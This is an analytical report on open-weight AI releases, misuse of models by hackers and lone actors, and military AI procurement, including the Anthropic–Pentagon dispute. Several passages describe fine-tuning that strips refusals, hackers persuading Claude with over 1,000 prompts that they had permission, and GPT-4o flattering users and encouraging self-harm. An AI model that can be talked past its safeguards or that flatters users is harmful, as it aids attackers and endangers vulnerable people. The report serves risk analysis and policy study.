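Open-source communities mostly spread capabilities that companies have already developed. The strongest open-weight models that Epoch AI compared in May 2026 came from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Volunteers, start-ups and researchers download the weights and adapt them. They might train a model further for one language or profession, merge it with another model, or compress it to run on a home computer. They then upload the result to a site like Hugging Face, where others can build on it. This work rarely creates a new general capability, but it can make an existing one cheaper and easier to use, with or without the original model's safeguards.

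Companies have commercial reasons to give models away. A free model attracts developers who may later pay for hosting or support, and it takes business from rivals that charge for access. A Chinese company can also win foreign customers who won't send their data to its servers. But companies choose which models to give away. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the stronger GPT-5, without its weights, two days later. People who adapt open models want recognition, privacy, lower costs or sometimes a model that doesn't refuse their requests, and few of them have a reason to pay for a safety test.

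### What a developer gives up

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why by contrasting two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after learning from outside tests that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because every copy runs independently of the company.

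The developer also can't see what people do with the model, close their accounts or repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak. Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model and remove its built-in refusals with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. After several people in different countries have modified a model, it may be hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

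### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. It found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an estimate of about three months in October 2025. The true gap could be larger, because developers may tune their models to well-known public tests.

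In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testers at AISI, separately estimated the lag for hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but not consistently enough to obstruct the tests.

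GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. About four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which scored similarly on individual hacking skills. Those scores don't make GLM-5.2 High, because OpenAI's definition also covers whole attacks, where GLM-5.2 was further behind.

AISI warns against applying its figure to anything except hacking. It also says the result can't be used to predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later tests support this caution. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to estimate the cyber lag at 6–7 months. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether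 the gap is growing or shrinking.

### What defenders could do in the interval

Suppose a lab finds in month 0 that its new model can exploit flaws in widely used software, and releases the model with safeguards in month 1. AISI measures the lag from one release to the other, so counting from month 1, a comparable open model would arrive between months 5 and 8. At first, only people able to rent several expensive chips could run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so a comparable model would run on such hardware by month 13.

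| Month | Who could have the capability | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab's staff | Prepare, if the lab warns them |
| 1 | The lab's customers, within its safeguards | Use the model to find flaws, and start writing fixes |
| 2–4 | The same people, and anyone who steals the weights | Test and install fixes, and isolate old systems that nobody can fix |
| 5–8 | Anyone who can rent the hardware | Use the open model too, and try to detect and contain attacks |
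| By 13 | Anyone with a good home computer | The same, against more attackers |

If software makers take two months to find and fix the flaws, and their customers take another two to install the fixes, the fixes are in place in month 5, just as the first open model might appear. Many organisations are slower. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix released almost two months earlier.

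Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Shortening that delay would help even if nobody could slow the spread of models.

If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. It could well take longer, because the lag was estimated from smaller advances than Astra.

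### How dangerous could OpenAI make gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They first trained a version to stop refusing, and it then refused almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. They then trained the model further in biology, with web access, and separately in hacking.

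The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio it roughly equalled o3 and scored about 3–5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training in hacking made little difference, even with 264 practice challenges. Every version scored below o3 on hacking tests, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

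OpenAI rated o3 below High in both areas. Its safety advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was below High too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released the weights.

This was a much better test than asking the published model dangerous questions. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported a test of this kind before release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that someone else might elicit stronger capabilities from the model. The model also fell only slightly short of High in biology. Less than three weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had released a closed system, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High.

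### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give users dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, but this had no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had better results with more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some without documents that appeared related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered models did much worse on questions about those topics, close to random guessing in one format, but about as well on general knowledge.

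The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it. The filtering held up through 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

That is a big improvement, but it wouldn't stop a well-equipped attacker. Each attempt took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could keep going. Good data may be harder to get, since the dataset used in these attempts and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A filtered model could also answer a dangerous question if someone gave it a paper containing the answer. No safeguard the team tested withstood every combination of attacks. The questions covered harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the study doesn't measure what anyone could do in a laboratory. Filtering may be less suitable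 for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Most of the 2026 research supports filtering training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

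Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. At a billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) weakens the case for filtering somewhat. Its experiments on the Deep Ignorance models indicate that leaving material out of training does not guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later, so developers would still need to test how well each filtered model resists further training. None of the models filtered in these studies was near the frontier, and DeepSeek's V3 is about a hundred times larger than the Deep Ignorance models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein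 Language Models* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the results apply to the biological models that universities publish.

### Military users

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Their system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and to answer military questions. Meta's licence banned military uses, and the company said this one was unauthorised.

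The researchers didn't say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. They had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Llama was no longer close to the frontier, so China probably gained little from this particular system. But it does show that a licence is weak protection against use by a foreign army, which the threat of a lawsuit from Meta is unlikely to deter. China's own companies now publish much stronger models anyway.

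The US Department of Defense told Reuters that open models had both benefits and drawbacks. A few days after Reuters published its report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and the contractor Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama for tasks such as planning operations. Open models suit this work because a military can run them on an isolated network and train them on secret data. Open weights probably make the most difference to smaller states that can neither pay for a closed model nor build their own, as a rich state could.

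### Licences, platforms and European law

Some licences allow people to do almost anything with a model. Others restrict what they may do, but a developer can enforce those restrictions only against someone it can identify and take to court.

Hosting platforms have more practical power because they can delete harmful models. But Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites host so many models that they have trouble reliably finding the ones that break their rules. Deleting a model also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

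The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright law. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and both fall below the law's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

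People who adapt models have even fewer obligations. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and hardly any volunteers use close to that much.

The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Government testers examine open models, but often too late to influence their release. In July, for example, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

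### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders study a model without needing its developer's permission. DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier, and some of AISI's research depends on access to weights. A developer could provide part of this benefit by giving the weights only to selected researchers, but it would then control who examines its model.

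Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can. Each is probably right about some defenders, since a technology company can start using a new model within days, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

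Open models also reduce dependence on a few labs. A user who holds a model's weights can keep using it even if a company raises its prices, changes its models or cuts off the user's country. But users still depend on the few companies that can afford to train the next model. If those companies stopped releasing weights, open-source communities could keep improving the models they had, but would probably fall further behind the companies each year.

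Developers are most persuaded by arguments about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests, so withholding gpt-oss would have protected the public very little. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, and it avoids counting information already available in a library as a risk of the model.

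Judging marginal risk works less well for a series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale and the best open model scores 90. Five companies then each release a model two points better than the last. Each can correctly say it added little, yet the fifth model reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend judging absolute risk as well. A company that stopped at 98 might still achieve nothing if a competitor published a model at 100 the next month. Few companies can train such a model, so they would be easier to bring into an agreement than the thousands of people who might adapt it. But the agreement would have to include both American and Chinese companies, and any one company that refused could undo it.

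## How much harm can lone actors and small groups do with AI?

Individuals and small gangs almost always use AI that others built. They subscribe to a commercial lab's model, download an open one or steal someone else's access. The harm they add therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much the model helps each attacker, multiplied by the number of people who try. If a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it adds an average of one successful attack among ten attackers and a thousand among ten thousand.

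### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were from the Boston area and had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

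The participants received only basic safety training. They had to find a procedure and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That difference is too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

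If the three core tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold gain on each would multiply to a 2.7-fold gain for the whole sequence. The team estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the sequence, probably because AI helped with some tasks much more than others. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and chemicals wrong. People with AI therefore requested their materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

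So few people finished the trial that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. It is better at ruling out very large effects. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier proposed a threshold for concern: a 10-point rise in the success rate among science and engineering graduates. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the effect of AI between a 10-point fall and a 7-point rise. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of that threshold, at least for novices with eight weeks to work.

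The result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Even GPT-5 came out only two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now beats most experts on the company's own test of laboratory troubleshooting. A better model could stop giving wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer of these mistakes. But better answers might not remove every barrier. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can.

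### Why good answers don't make a good laboratory worker

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Virologists developed its 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts got only 21.1% of the text-only questions right, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Leading models outperform experts on tests of this kind, yet they gave the novices in the trial little measurable help.

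Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice has to notice which details matter, ask about them and recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Some participants may have been poor at using AI, although those who used it more did no better at growing cells. A model's high test score may therefore be more worrying when the user is a trained scientist, who can ask the right question and catch the mistakes.

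The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the DNA fragments, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all of that in secret, with a far more dangerous virus.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If DNA orders also had to be screened and AI models had stronger safeguards as well, the estimate fell to about 0.4%.

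These figures cover epidemics caused by anyone, so they aren't directly comparable with Righetti's estimate for lone attackers and very small groups. Both studies estimate that AI will multiply the risk by five or more, and both rest on judgement. The experts answered before Hong and colleagues published their results, and may have assumed that a model that matched virologists on written tests would help an amateur as much as a virologist could. That assumption was probably too pessimistic for the models of 2025. The fall to 0.4% is encouraging, but it depends partly on safeguards that users of open-weight models can remove.

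### What criminals have done with AI

Hacking needs no laboratory, and a hacker can often repeat a failed attempt within minutes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one person who used the company's model, Claude, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways into their networks, helped to break in, sorted the stolen files and suggested how much each victim could pay. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The hacker was probably not a beginner, because they had given Claude a list of preferred methods.

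A South Korean case allows a clearer comparison of a gang's work before and after it used AI. In October 2026, Seoul police announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations since September 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*). The alleged ringleader began with a tool that searches websites for flaws. He turned to generative AI in late August 2026, and the group used it to hack 60 of its victims, according to Segye Ilbo, a Seoul newspaper. If all 60 hacks came after that change, the gang's pace rose more than tenfold, from two or three victims a month to 60 in about seven weeks.

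These are still police allegations, and the ringleader had spent three years carrying out simulated attacks at a security company. The extra break-ins did not make the group rich. Cybernews' *High risk, no reward*, citing the broadcaster SBS, reports that the group demanded about $272,000 from 38 organisations, but only one paid, handing over $226. Police are checking whether other victims paid without reporting it.

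Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026 and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped the activist get into at least four of these by exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The activist also used the stolen data and tens of millions of entries from older leaks to build a searchable dark web site that exposed people linked to a political movement. Anthropic believes that a campaign like this would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That judgement is about hackers in general, so it doesn't show how much this activist's own abilities grew.

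Even someone with little skill can now use AI agents to break into companies. One amateur used Claude and OpenAI agents to hack 14 companies (Kashif, 2026, *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*), with very simple prompts (Ahmed, 2026, *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*). However, the agents did not make up for all of the hacker's mistakes. The hacker left clues to their identity and apparently earned nothing.

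Anthropic selects its published cases because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks more broadly at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

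The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. This supports the idea that AI can partly replace skill. But the score measures how worrying the use looked to Anthropic and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

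These crimes hurt a lot of people, but none caused close to the $10 billion in damage that the White House attributed to NotPetya. In most of them, criminals stole data and then made threats, which they were already doing without AI.

### What still holds individuals back

Most criminals want money. A gang that hopes for a ransom has little reason to destroy its victims' systems permanently, and no reason to start an epidemic. People who want mass deaths are rare, and few of them have the necessary skill or patience. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members and still failed with biological weapons.

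Biological attackers also need equipment, materials and somewhere to work unseen. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research, all involving researchers connected to institutions. These researchers already had training, and some had access to laboratories. This is only weak evidence that lone attackers are rare, because someone who used an open model at home would not appear in Anthropic's records.

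Each accomplice makes a crime harder to keep secret, which gives the public some protection. The Seoul gang recruited people through Telegram to phone victims and press them to pay, and police caught several of these callers before they identified the ringleader. AI could weaken this protection by doing work that once required a team. The French-speaking activist had no accomplice who could inform on the campaign or make a careless mistake.

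### What monitoring and policing can catch

AI companies monitor their accounts with automated filters and human investigators, ban people they catch, and share some evidence with the authorities and other companies. This gives them a chance to notice a plan before anyone carries it out, which police rarely have. But persistent users can get past a model's refusals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026), hackers sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts to convince it that they had permission to test Mexican government systems, then stole 195 million identity records with its help. Anthropic banned the accounts after an investigation.

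Bans don't always last either. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator of a service that gave researchers hidden access to Claude was back within days after being banned. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with stolen API keys. These codes let a customer's software use a model, so the activist's requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

Some labs now check who a customer is before allowing sensitive work. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems, and argues that advanced biological help also belongs in programmes for trusted users. These checks make sense because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. However, attackers can still use stolen accounts, and the checks make work harder for honest researchers who can't easily prove who they are.

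Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model an attacker used. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were given ready-made DNA fragments, but a real attacker would usually have to buy them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, recommends that the United States require suppliers to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Suppliers would also have to verify customers and report those who failed the checks. A central system would look for people who split a dangerous sequence into several small orders.

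Ordinary policing worked in Seoul, but only after the damage had begun. Police started investigating in June after one victim complained, and they caught the first accomplices in July. They used server logs to trace the alleged ringleader and arrested him on 15 October. He had turned to AI in late August, so the gang probably attacked most of its victims while police were already investigating. A contagious virus could spread around the world in the four months it took to arrest him.

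### Will individuals become the main danger?

Anthropic argues that intent, more than sophistication, now separates state hackers from criminals and activists. If that is right, it matters a great deal that individuals far outnumber states. Cheap access and better open models would give more individuals the means to act. Sandberg and Nelson's model supports this, since weak attackers gain most when an attack requires fewer steps.

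Skill and organisation still limit what people can do with AI. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had professional experience. Anthropic reports that people still chose the targets, and that humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. In biology, about 95% of novices failed to complete the core tasks even with AI, a laboratory and ready-made DNA. States can use the same models, and they already have trained staff, laboratories and protection from the police.

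The argument that AI makes individuals more dangerous is already convincing for theft and extortion, since one person can attack dozens of organisations in a few weeks. It is much weaker for catastrophes, but the evidence on both comes from older or less capable models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, so its cases show what people did with weaker ones. In biology, the danger from individuals would grow most if AI helped with the hardest step, which still seems to be the practical work. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with the models of late 2026 would be the most direct way to find out whether AI now helps with that work.

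## What are states and militaries building, buying and using?

Governments now get most of their advanced AI from companies. The best evidence comes from the United States, where journalists can sue for copies of government contracts and courts publish their rulings. It shows fairly clearly what the Department of Defense buys. There is much less evidence about how soldiers and intelligence officers use the models, and almost none about whether any agency has secretly trained a powerful model of its own.

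### Commercial models on secret networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information, so the arrangement is closer to joint development than to an ordinary software purchase.

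On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put advanced AI on its secret and top-secret networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* says newer suppliers reported that the military now needed less than three months to bring a company onto these networks, down from 18 months or longer. Anthropic's vetting for a top-secret clearance had taken 18 months. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon sped up the process by cutting needless paperwork or by dropping useful checks.

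For less sensitive work, the department has a platform called GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people used in its first five months. It first offered Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Government versions of these models can be less useful than the public ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, although the department had announced that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. This is one person's experience of an unclassified system, but it doesn't suggest that the military is far ahead of its suppliers.

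The most consequential known use is in Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a department official who said American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran. This Chinese analysis relies largely on American documents and Western press reports. People familiar with Maven told the BBC that it fed data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

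A model's effect on any particular strike is much harder to establish. On 28 February an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Experts concluded that a munition that hit a compound a few metres away was probably an American Tomahawk missile. Fudan University declines to blame AI because no public evidence shows that Maven or any model selected the target. An old map or a human mistake could have had the same result.

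Other governments buy these systems too. In November, Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, which NATO's operational command also uses (Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*). Poland's defence minister promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, but Poland will depend on an American company to maintain and update the software.

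A state could still train a frontier model in secret, though the project's size would make it hard to hide. Secretly adapting an existing model is much more plausible because it takes a fraction of the hardware, and the department has already discussed plans to do so.

### Training on secret data

Models on classified networks can read a secret document that a user gives them, but they don't permanently learn from it. The Pentagon wants to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review. Companies would train copies of their models in approved data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

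An unnamed defence official described the plan. The department intended first to test models on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Nobody has publicly confirmed that training on secret data has begun.

If it does, the resulting model might recognise a missile launcher that an ordinary model would miss. It might also reveal a secret to a user who has clearance for a different subject. The original developer's safety tests would no longer fully cover the model, so someone with clearance would have to test it again.

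### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the defence department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude Gov differed from the public product. Anthropic's policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could enforce those bans only through the contract.

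In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy millions of separate records of people's movements and purchases, then have a model combine them into a profile of each person.

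The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). But the department objected to giving a supplier a say in how it used the software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

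Both sides had a reasonable point. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the law is out of date, and the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law permits in a secret programme.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

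### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

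Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The government had at first suggested that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, but it later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a risk, and the department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

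The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Its case concerned a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, concluding that it acted because of the contract dispute.

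Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. This would affect other labs besides Anthropic, because labs train refusals into nearly all their models. A lab that sells to the department may now see a safeguard as a legal risk and remove it without being asked.

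### Leaving Claude

Hegseth had allowed six months, until late August, to remove Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He considered the department's earlier reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. He also claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

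The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Several described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless some parts of the platform moved off Claude later than others. It was difficult for outsiders to check whether the department had followed even a minister's public order to stop using a well-known product.

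On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to hear it, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

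There was no sign of a decision by the start of December. The designation Lin rejected had no force, but the one the D.C. Circuit upheld still kept Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies could use Claude.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so defence contractors could not use Claude for their work (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The court record describes much narrower limits by the end of the negotiations. It also shows that the government was discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model, which Michael had called "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding software flaws.

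### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier classified contract, including Anthropic's. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Google signed a classified agreement in April. The table compares the published or reported terms.

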